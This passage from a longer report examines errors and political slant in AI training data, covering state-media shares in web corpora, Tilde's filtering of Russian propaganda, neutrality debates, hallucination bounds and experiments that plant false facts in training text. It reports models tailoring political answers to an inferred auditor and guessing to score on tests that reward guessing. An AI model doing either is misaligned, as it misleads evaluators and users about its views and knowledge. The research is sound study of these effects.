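Smaller data sets that people have labelled with care also contain errors. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten well-known test sets, which researchers use to measure their models' accuracy. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels, and human reviewers confirmed that about half were wrong. The team estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6 percent in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

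Later work has found similar problems in text. In 2024, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, contained errors. MMLU was one of the tests Penedo and colleagues used to choose their filters.

Data sets made for fact-checking have the same weakness. Usmanova and colleagues cite an agreement score of 0.33 among annotators judging the evidence in the Wikipedia climate collection, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When two people relabelled a sample of the systems' errors for the new study, their agreement was 0.55. The researchers therefore treat differences of less than about 5 percentage points between systems as possible noise in the labels.

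People check claims better when the question is narrow and someone has already found the evidence. Niwa and colleagues showed two new reviewers 50 claims, each with the passage that the original checkers had relied on. Both reviewers agreed with the original label on 47 of them. A company with 10,000 job applications could check its labels this way and achieve a low error rate. It could not promise zero errors, so the words "to the best extent possible" in the EU's Article 10 are necessary even for small data sets.

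### Checking publishers instead of claims

A developer that cannot check each claim can at least find out who published it. Li and colleagues did this for state media, which they define as outlets that a national government owns, runs or heavily influences. The definition covers the BBC and Russia's RT. It does not cover private newspapers that print state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government scripts or selects.

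The researchers started from State Media Monitor, a database that sorts outlets into seven categories by funding, ownership and editorial control. They merged the categories into two groups, "controlled" and "independent". A language model suggested web addresses for each outlet, and people checked and corrected them, leaving 1,183 addresses from 173 countries. Software then extracted every page with a matching address from FineWeb and from FineWeb-2, a companion corpus in other languages.

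After the team dropped countries and languages with little text, their data set, WorldStateMedia, had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Crawlers often save the same page more than once, and counting each web address only once leaves 58 million articles.

State media supplied only 0.36 percent of pages in the English web data in 2013, 0.6 percent in early 2017 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Controlled outlets' share of those state-media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025.

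Most of the rise came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady. From late 2024, the number of pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of what it had been, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking web crawlers.

Multiplying the percentages gives each group's share of all English pages. Controlled state media rose from about 0.14 percent in 2013 to 0.18 percent in 2025, while independent state media fell from about 0.22 percent to 0.01 percent. The 93 percent figure is therefore mainly due to the decline of independent broadcasters in the corpus, and much less to an increase in government propaganda.

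The figures also depend on which year's ratings are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, although some outlets have changed category. The US government's international broadcasters, including Voice of America, moved from independent to controlled in 2025, and the United States has more pages in the English data than any other country. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises, from 33 to 82 percent, but ends lower than with the 2025 ratings.

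Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers, such as protecting work they hope to license. EU copyright law lets them reserve their rights against commercial data mining, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those reservations. But governments that want to spread their message have little reason to block crawlers. A developer that follows the copyright rules could end up with a less balanced selection of news, unless it pays for licences.

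State media make up a much larger share of pages in languages with little text online. They supplied 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages, 8.3 percent of Turkmen and 7.8 percent of Belarusian, mostly from outlets that governments control. The Uyghur figure includes any government's outlets, not only China's, and the Uyghur collection has only 166,000 pages. Independent public broadcasters supplied 6.8 percent of Māori pages and 6.4 percent of Scottish Gaelic. State media supplied only 0.2 percent of Chinese pages, because there is so much other Chinese text.

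None of these figures measures truth, and the researchers say they do not judge any outlet's accuracy. A controlled outlet may report football results accurately, and independent outlets may publish mistakes. An audit of publishers can show a developer where its text comes from and which governments could have influenced it, but someone would still have to read the articles to check whether they are accurate.

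### The retrieval experiment on disputed territories

Li and colleagues also tested whether state media could influence a model that is given them while answering. They used 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, belongs to. For each question, software searched a collection for the most closely related documents and gave them to the model with the question, a technique called retrieval. The researchers asked about each territory in the languages of the countries that claim it and compared the answers.

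The team varied the language and source of the documents. Some models received a country's English-language state media, aimed mostly at foreigners, while others received articles in the country's own language. The search covered either one claimant's outlets, matched to the language of the question, or all the claimants' outlets pooled together. For comparison, the team also ran the models with Wikipedia articles and with no documents.

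When the models retrieved one country's state media, their answers moved toward that country's claims, and English-language articles had the strongest effect. The researchers measured bias as the relative gap between answers in the language of the country that controls a territory and answers in the other claimants' languages. For two of the four models, English-language articles from a single country pushed this gap above 100 percent. Combining articles from the claimants' outlets made answers more consistent across languages.

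State media also lowered the study's measure of factuality in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2, while Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8. This result is weaker than it looks because the study's correct answers came from Wikipedia, which gave an advantage to a model that had just been given Wikipedia text. An answer about a disputed border can also differ from Wikipedia's without being factually wrong.

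The four models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were also old by the time the study appeared. The experiment is good evidence that models of that generation could be influenced by the documents they were given, but it did not test the effect of training on the same articles.

### Filtering Russian text for propaganda

Tilde, a language-technology company in Latvia, has gone further and removed text because of its likely political slant. With EU support, it built an open model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) explains how the developers filtered the model's training data for Russian state propaganda. They believe they were the first to do this when training a language model.

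They first filtered by web address. For each language, they looked at the 300 most frequent sites and removed unsafe or low-quality ones. They also applied blacklists of sites linked to propaganda and disinformation, including outlets under EU sanctions, sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator, and the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 sites that spread pro-Russian material in many languages.

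The team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text. It therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters, using a statistical method that groups texts by words that tend to occur together. It deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics, which removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. Russian still supplied 77.5 billion of the model's 2 trillion training tokens.

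Bergmanis and colleagues give two main reasons for blocking the Pravda network. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence language models more than human readers, and an audit by the company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated its false narratives in about a third of their answers. These are strong reasons, and blocking the network's known web addresses is a precise way to act on them.

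The second reason is that Russian law suppresses some views. Publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, and other laws restrict positive statements about LGBT people. Most Russian-language web pages come from Russia, so they are likely to express a single view on these subjects. The developers argue that writers in the other languages can and do express a range of views.

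That account of the data's problems is reasonable, but deleting whole topics is a crude remedy. The filter selects pages by topic, so it would remove an exiled journalist's report on the war along with a ministry's version, as well as accurate articles about medieval Novgorod if they fell into a history cluster. In this respect it resembles the keyword lists in China's standards, although Tilde's aim was to offset censorship. The developers acknowledge that they may have lost some of the social and cultural nuance found in sources such as forums.

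The comparison with other languages is also open to question. Li and colleagues report that state media supplied 1.0 percent of Russian pages, but 3.1 percent of Hungarian, 3.4 percent of Turkish and 7.0 percent of Serbian pages in Latin script. Most of these state media pages came from controlled outlets. TildeOpen covers the last three languages and filtered none of them by topic. The percentages suggest that a consistent policy would have looked at more than one language, though they don't refute the argument for treating Russian differently, because Russia's criminal penalties also affect private writers.

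Tilde also did not measure whether the filter worked. The developers do not report how many of the deleted documents contained false claims or how many were accurate. They could not afford to train a second model on the unfiltered data for comparison. They did not test the finished model for political bias, because they knew of no suitable tests for most of its languages. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

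## Can training data be objective about contested questions?

Tilde deleted whole subjects from its Russian text because it expected the pages on them to be one-sided. A developer that wanted to keep those subjects would need some idea of what counts as a fair selection of pages, which depends on why people disagree about each subject.

### Why people disagree

Some questions have settled answers. The Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815, and nobody would balance a corpus by adding pages that give the date as 1825.

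Other factual questions stay open because the evidence is weak or mixed. Economists have argued for decades about whether a modest rise in the minimum wage reduces employment. The effect, if there is one, is small and hard to separate from other changes in the local economy.

Governments can keep a dispute going even after the evidence is strong. In 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. A Dutch court found in 2022 that the missile was a Russian-made Buk, fired from territory that pro-Russian separatists controlled. The Russian government rejects this account.

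Whether the state should provide free childcare is a question of values. Researchers can estimate what a scheme would cost and how many parents would return to work. People who agree on these estimates may still disagree about whether it is fair to tax childless people to pay for it.

### Rules for choosing the documents

Suppose a developer has room for 1,200 documents about the minimum wage. In an invented survey, 55 percent of the public think a rise costs jobs, 35 percent think it makes little difference and 10 percent think it creates jobs, while the shares among labour economists are 30, 60 and 10 percent. Each plausible rule for an "objective" selection gives a different data set.

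| Rule | Costs jobs | Little difference | Creates jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public's majority view | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| The most common expert view | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Every view equally | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| In proportion to the public | 660 | 420 | 120 |
| In proportion to experts | 360 | 720 | 120 |

The top two rows have no documents in common. Even the equal rule's result depends on how the developer counts views. Splitting "costs jobs" into "costs a few jobs" and "costs many jobs" would give that side 600 documents instead of 400. Under the proportional rules, the result depends on which people the developer counts. Russia has about eight times as many people as the Netherlands, so if most people in each country believed their own government about MH17, a poll of both countries would favour the Russian account.

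For Waterloo, the expert view is clearly the right choice. For the minimum wage, representing expert views in proportion seems best, because the experts' disagreement is useful information. The same approach can work for MH17 if the experts are independent of the governments involved. It doesn't work for childcare, because nobody is an expert on how much weight fairness to taxpayers deserves. There the developer has to choose between giving each view equal space, which may treat a tiny fringe the same as a mass movement, and giving each view space in proportion to its public support, which reproduces whatever opinion is popular.

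Balancing sources by political side can also reduce accuracy somewhat on factual questions. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) tested two fact-checking chatbots, one limited to left-leaning web sources and the other to right-leaning ones. The left bot correctly labelled 88 to 91 percent of true headlines, compared with 80 to 86 percent for the right bot. Their accuracy was closer on false headlines. Both bots had to include a fact-checking site where possible, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do on partisan sources alone.

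### What political views do real corpora contain?

A developer that collects web text without applying any of these rules gets views in proportion to how much people write about them. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political leaning of the training data for three open models, including Olmo 3, whose filtering Ettinger and colleagues documented. They randomly sampled up to 500,000 documents from each data set, leaving out code, mathematics and text not in English. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

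| Data set | Model and stage | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Olmo 3, post-training on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
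| DPO mix | Olmo 3, post-training on preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

About 95 percent of the pretraining documents were neutral, mostly because they weren't about politics. Left-leaning documents always outnumbered right-leaning ones, and the imbalance was greatest in the small post-training sets.

The exact ratios are uncertain. On news articles that people had already rated, the classifier correctly identified 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. But its instructions gave "estate tax" as an example of a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. "Estate tax" is the tax's legal name in the United States, so the classifier may have counted some neutral accounting pages as left-leaning.

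The classifier also gave a political label to 14 percent of the neutral news articles. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because it flagged at most about 6 percent of them, but the team's test on web documents could not measure that rate because it included no neutral ones. A cruder check, which counted articles from left- and right-leaning American news outlets, gave a result in the same direction as the classifier's.

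To compare the data with the models' answers, Ceron and colleagues scored both on eight issues, such as migration, social welfare and environmental protection. A data set's score on an issue was

(S − O) ÷ (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. With 300 documents for expanding welfare and 100 against, the score is 0.5. The researchers then asked the models about 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They put each statement in 72 different ways and sampled 30 answers each time, which gave 2,160 answers per statement.

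The models' scores closely followed those of their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Ceron and colleagues stress that this does not establish cause. Each correlation is also based on only eight issues, and Pythia's was not statistically significant. The pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so Olmo's answers would probably match Falcon's training data almost as well as its own. The study is good evidence that models and English web text lean the same way, but it doesn't show how far a model's answers would move if a developer changed the corpus.

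*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined one corpus, C4, which is a cleaned version of Common Crawl with about 365 million documents, according to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026). The researchers chose 15 sensitive topics and had language models rate documents while playing characters with different politics. They then used equivalence tests to check whether the average ratings were close enough to the midpoint to count as neutral. C4 leaned clearly left on social topics such as gender equality, abortion and LGBTQ rights, but was fairly balanced on economics.

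The detailed figures come second-hand from a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*. It reports that C4 leans left on 11 of the 15 topics (73 percent). The correlation between C4's positions and a model's answers was 0.56 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B. The Gemma correlation is too weak to be statistically significant with 15 topics. Both are much lower than the figures from Ceron and colleagues, perhaps partly because the models were compared with C4 and not with their own training data.

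The summary also shows how much the ratings depended on the rater. On a scale where negative numbers mean left, one character rated an editorial about tax reform −0.2 and two others rated it 0.6. Averaging over the characters is sensible, but the midpoint then depends on which characters the researchers invented.

Earlier research, notably by Feng, Park, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2023), linked the politics of training data to model behaviour. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, dispute that pretraining is the main source of models' political leanings, at least on international politics. They tested seven open models before and after post-training, giving them short accounts of incidents between two countries, such as a border skirmish, and asking which country had acted more justifiably.

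Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Afterwards, six of the seven had shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shifted the most, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in favour of China, though no other model ended up clearly pro-China.

The two results are compatible. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a multiple-choice question may not reveal the political leanings of a model that has had no post-training, and Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 already leaned left on domestic policy before post-training. Post-training also uses data, and Olmo's post-training data was more lopsided than its web text. An inspector who sampled only the pretraining corpus could miss much of what determines a model's political answers.

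### When training on facts produces a political lean

A developer might try to avoid the problem by training only on uncontroversial facts. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tests a similar approach with reward models, which score answers so that developers can train another model to produce high-scoring ones.

The researchers trained 12 reward models, one for each combination of three sizes of Pythia model and four data sets of correct and incorrect statements. One data set covered common misconceptions, another school science and a third facts from Wikipedia. The fourth was a list of 4,000 very obvious truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

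The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 cases, and the gap was usually bigger for larger models. But the lean varied by topic. When the study's overall effect is added to its topic effects, the left-leaning statement scored 0.23 points higher on labour unions and 0.07 higher on climate change, while the right-leaning statement scored 0.15 points higher on the death penalty and 0.03 higher on taxation.

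One possible cause of the lean is political material hidden among the facts. Fulay and colleagues found that such material made up about 2 percent of the misconceptions data and less than 1 percent of the rest. They removed what they found before training, but the lean still appeared.

Style is another possible explanation for the lean. If false statements contain the word "not" more often, and right-leaning ones do too, a reward model could score both lower even if it had learned nothing about truth. The team tested this with a simple model that used only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean on the machine-written facts but not on the other three data sets. A later paper, *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), makes style harder to dismiss. Its classifier used only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and its number of negations. On a newer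 version of the misconceptions data, TruthfulQA, it separated correct from incorrect answers with 69 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Namjoo and colleagues did not test whether the same features separate left-leaning from right-leaning statements, which the style explanation also requires.

The lean may instead come from pretraining. Pythia learned from the Pile, which has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text among the four pretraining sets that Ceron and colleagues examined. Reward models can inherit values from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models favoured words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones favoured words about love and friendship, even when both had the same further training.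 The study did not examine left-right political lean.

The results by topic don't fit well with another possible explanation, that the left is right more often and so a model that learns to recognise truth learns to prefer left-leaning statements. If this were the main cause, the lean should be largest where one side rejects a scientific consensus. But the gap on climate change was close to the study's baseline, and the largest gap was on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values.

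The test statements weaken every explanation because GPT-3.5 wrote all of them and may have phrased one side's views in a way that is more natural for other models. The most likely cause seems to be inheritance from pretraining, with some contribution from style, but the study does not establish this.

Later studies have found related effects without repeating the experiment. *Large Means Left* (2025) asked open models questions from a German voting-advice website, and the larger models leaned further left. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained classifiers to recognise truth from a model's internal activity, using only uncontroversial statements. When they then told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, the classifiers' truth ratings of controversial claims slanted towards the assigned character. This suggests the lean could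 arise without any political facts in the data, since the internal signal for "true" may partly reflect what the current speaker would accept.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left by default but moved right when the prompt suggested that a conservative was asking. Some of the political lean that researchers measure may therefore reflect the model's inference about who is running the test.

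### Is political neutrality possible?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no system can avoid taking positions. Views halfway between left and right are political positions too. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. It would also be impossible to confirm that a developer had achieved neutrality, because the developer's intentions are hidden and the effects of its choices are uncertain.

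The first difficulty is deciding which views to include in a corpus. Ceron and colleagues reject equal balance as a goal because it would give defenses of Nazism the same opportunity as every other opinion. Any rule that excludes them depends on a judgment about which opinions are acceptable.

Hagendorff (2025) goes further in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, arguing that neutrality would be undesirable even if it were possible. Developers try to make models honest and harmless. An honest model follows the best evidence, including on climate change and vaccines, where people on the far right are more likely to reject it. A harmless model emphasizes fairness and avoiding harm, while developers' guidelines rarely mention the loyalty, authority and sanctity that many conservatives also value. A model that is both honest and harmless will therefore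 lean left, and correcting the lean would make it less honest or more harmful.

The part about honesty is persuasive, and no developer should add climate denial to a corpus just for balance. But it covers only questions with a factual answer, and expert conclusions on those don't always favor the left, as with the safety of approved genetically modified foods.

The part about harm is weaker, because opponents of abortion also believe they are preventing harm. They disagree with supporters about who can be harmed. Hagendorff cites the Fulay study as evidence that truthfulness makes models lean left, but he wrote before the newer findings about surface cues, and he doesn't discuss the topics on which the models leaned right.

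Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree. Someone who can't define a neutral corpus can still see that 900 pages for free childcare and 100 against is less balanced than 500 of each. They propose eight ways to get closer:

- For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all the reasonable views, or take a side and label it as biased.
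- A whole system can treat similar questions and users alike, mirror each user's own views, or come with a published account of its leanings.
- Across the market, people can choose among models with different leanings.

Refusing to answer contested questions can keep people from learning their rights, and a model that mirrors its users may entrench what they already think. Presenting all the reasonable views comes closest to what most people mean by balance, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a weak case can look as strong as a strong one when the two appear side by side.

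Some of these approximations already work fairly well. Fisher and colleagues tested models that are now old and found that GPT-4o presented several views on 99 percent of their political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21 percent. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and human checkers agreed with its labels only 75 percent of the time. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) classified 80.8 percent of GPT's answers in real conversations as neutral, 12.8 percent as liberal and 6.5 percent as conservative.

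Training can also make a model more even-handed. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for showing the same sentiment and helpfulness towards both sides substantially reduced its hidden bias. Users seem to value neutrality. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left lean in popular models, and that more users trusted answers from models prompted to be more neutral.

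These replies make the US demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" more workable if "neutral" means treating comparable questions alike. They help less with a rule about training data, because most of them change a model's answers rather than its corpus. Refusing a question or adapting to the reader, for example, can only happen when the model answers. A developer can include a wider range of views in the corpus and publish what it contains. Ceron and colleagues favour publication because it doesn't require agreement on what "neutral" means.

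### Mainstream opinion as the standard

A government can avoid the argument over balance by naming an authority. China's standard names "mainstream perception", and another country could name its national academy of sciences or statistics office.

There is a serious case for requiring developers to follow a published consensus. They cannot investigate every dispute, and if the law sets no standard, a few private companies will decide which views count as reasonable. A published consensus gives them all the same rule, and an inspector can check whether they followed it. Schools already work this way when they teach from an official curriculum. A consensus standard also keeps fringe claims from getting equal space on settled science. In a democracy, citizens who dislike an official position can vote out the government behind it, but they have no vote on a company's filtering rules.

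The main objection is that agreement is evidence of truth only when people are free to disagree. Suppose five historians investigate an event separately, and each has a 70 percent chance of reaching the right answer to a yes-or-no question. If the two answers seemed equally likely at the start and all five historians agree, the odds that they are right are

(0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1.

If four of them repeat the fifth, the odds fall to about 2.3 to 1. If all five repeat a ministry that would have said the same thing whatever had happened, their agreement leaves the odds even.

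An official consensus is least reliable on questions like who shot down flight MH17, where a government is a party to the dispute and can punish people who contradict it. Mainstream opinion also differs between languages, so developers would have to choose which to follow. A corpus that followed the mainstream in each language could teach a model to blame Russia for MH17 when answering in Dutch and Ukraine when answering in Russian.

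Even a freely formed consensus on a question of value shows only which view is popular. In 1900, mainstream opinion in most countries opposed votes for women, so a corpus that met the standard that year would have included little suffragist writing.

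## Would accurate data make a model truthful?

Even if a developer somehow removed every false statement from a web-scale corpus, a model trained on it would still produce falsehoods after pretraining, because some of them come from the way models learn. Rules about training data, however, assume that a model trained on accurate text will give accurate answers.

### Why true data can produce false answers

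*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that under certain conditions a pretrained model must hallucinate at some minimum rate, even if its training data contains no errors. The result concerns arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from anything else it has learned, such as a person's birthday or what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. Whether 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

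The result applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she gives a 30 percent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in the kind of text it learned from. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low could predict text better by correcting them.

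In simplified form, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small correction terms.

The "share of facts seen once" is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of factual statements, counting repeats.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all true. Eighty million concern people whose birthdays appear several times, such as Einstein. The other 20 million, or 20 percent, concern people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary.

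If we remove one statement from the corpus at random, there is a 20 percent chance that nothing else in the corpus gives that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, there is a roughly 20 percent chance that the next birthday statement someone writes will be about someone whose birthday is not in the corpus. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20 percent of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It has no information about which of these dates are right, so 364 out of 365 will be wrong.

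A model that only repeated birthdays from its corpus would avoid these errors, but it would not be calibrated, because it would assign all its probability to statements that make up only 80 percent of new text.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With N statements in the corpus and 364 wrong dates per person, their correction terms are 2 ÷ 364 and (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N. For 100 million statements, the bound becomes

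0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18.

A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18 percent of birthday questions wrong, if users asked about people as often as the corpus mentions them. The theorem is informative only for large collections, because with 10,000 statements the correction terms would add up to about 0.9 and make the bound useless.

None of this depends on errors in the data, so a law requiring every birthday in the corpus to be correct would not change the 18 percent. Heavy filtering could raise it, because if two pages give a person's birthday and a filter deletes one of them, that birthday then appears only once in the corpus.

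The result is narrower than the 2023 paper's title suggests. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that appear more than once in the training data, such as the titles of well-known books, so invented references must have other causes. The bound also applies only to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which both papers reproduce, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

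Some researchers think hallucination is unavoidable even with accurate data. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". That program never hallucinates in the ordinary sense, though it would fail Xu's test, which seems to count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. A model can therefore in principle avoid asserting what it doesn't know, even though it can't know everything.

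### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it lacks an answer. The *System Hallucination Scale* paper cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, so they often have the information needed to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from using that information.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random can expect 1/365 of a point, which is more than it would get for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme suggests that "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing some falsehoods.

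Ratings can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who compare answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent ones. Reward models learn that preference from their choices, and the language model then learns to sound sure.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions should state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t ÷ (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90 percent, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure of its answer could then expect

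0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point,

and would do better to decline. At 95 percent confidence it could expect half a point and should answer.

Giving a model a search engine reduces hallucination, but the model can still gain by guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, already penalises wrong answers and gives zero points for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, reported in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

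The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It is meant to measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the November 2026 rate at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. The table gives figures for four other leading models, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The numbers marked "about" are calculated from the firm's published scores. "Effort" is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

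| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gives the most correct answers, but it also gives more than twice as many wrong answers as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A user who wants as many answers as possible might prefer Fable, while one who cannot check them might prefer Carbon.

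Differences in the accuracy of training data are unlikely to explain this gap. The companies don't publish their corpora, so nobody can rule it out, but they all draw on much the same web. On the leaderboard, Carbon's rate is 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort, although the training data is identical. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has a rate of only 8 percent, so a model can often decline to answer without knowing very much.

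These figures suggest that guessing depends mostly on post-training and settings. They also complicate the explanation that tests reward guessing, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on many of the same tests. Developers evidently have some choice about how far to follow that incentive, and a firm can gain by reducing guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's improvement on Artificial Analysis' overall index to fewer hallucinations.

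The measure treats every wrong answer as a guess, but a model trained on many pages that repeat the same myth may state it with high confidence. Training the model to decline when unsure would not prevent that error, so this weakness matters for data rules.

### What models learn from false text

Several recent experiments have tested the effects of false training text. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on text that included 1,000 false statements for each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models received the same text with the correct capitals in the same positions. When asked directly about the capitals, the models trained on falsehoods preferred the wrong answer in 96 to 100 percent of cases.

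The effect on decisions was much smaller. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards. Its only clues were the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. Models trained on falsehoods led the program to the planted capital 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls did.

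But the false statements caused other errors too. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the program picked the right card 88 percent of the time after true training and 62 percent after false training, and the planted capital accounted for less than half of the difference. At a lower dose of false statements, the program still gave some facts correctly when asked directly, but made more wrong picks when it had to use them. Later training on the truth restored the direct answers but only partly corrected the picks. A regulator who tests a chatbot only by asking it plain factual questions could miss these errors.

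The same study used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people and charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires, but Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, and then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

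| Training text | Answers that claimed arson arrests |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Most of the prompts did not mention arson. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, the misleading wording produced claims of arson arrests even when the figure in the text was 24, so a fact-checker who checked only the figures would have passed that text.

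These experiments show that correcting training documents can make a model more accurate about their subjects. The false documents did little harm to accuracy on other subjects, though. On a general exam, a model trained on false capitals scored 4.4 points lower than before, but a model trained on the true capitals lost almost as much. The bushfire passages made up about 1.8 percent of the training text, far more than one false story would normally occupy in a web-scale corpus, which would also contain accurate reports on the same subject.

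Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch to examine that kind of competition. Each mathematical problem appeared twice in the data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced what it had read would therefore put 50 percent of its probability on the correct solution.

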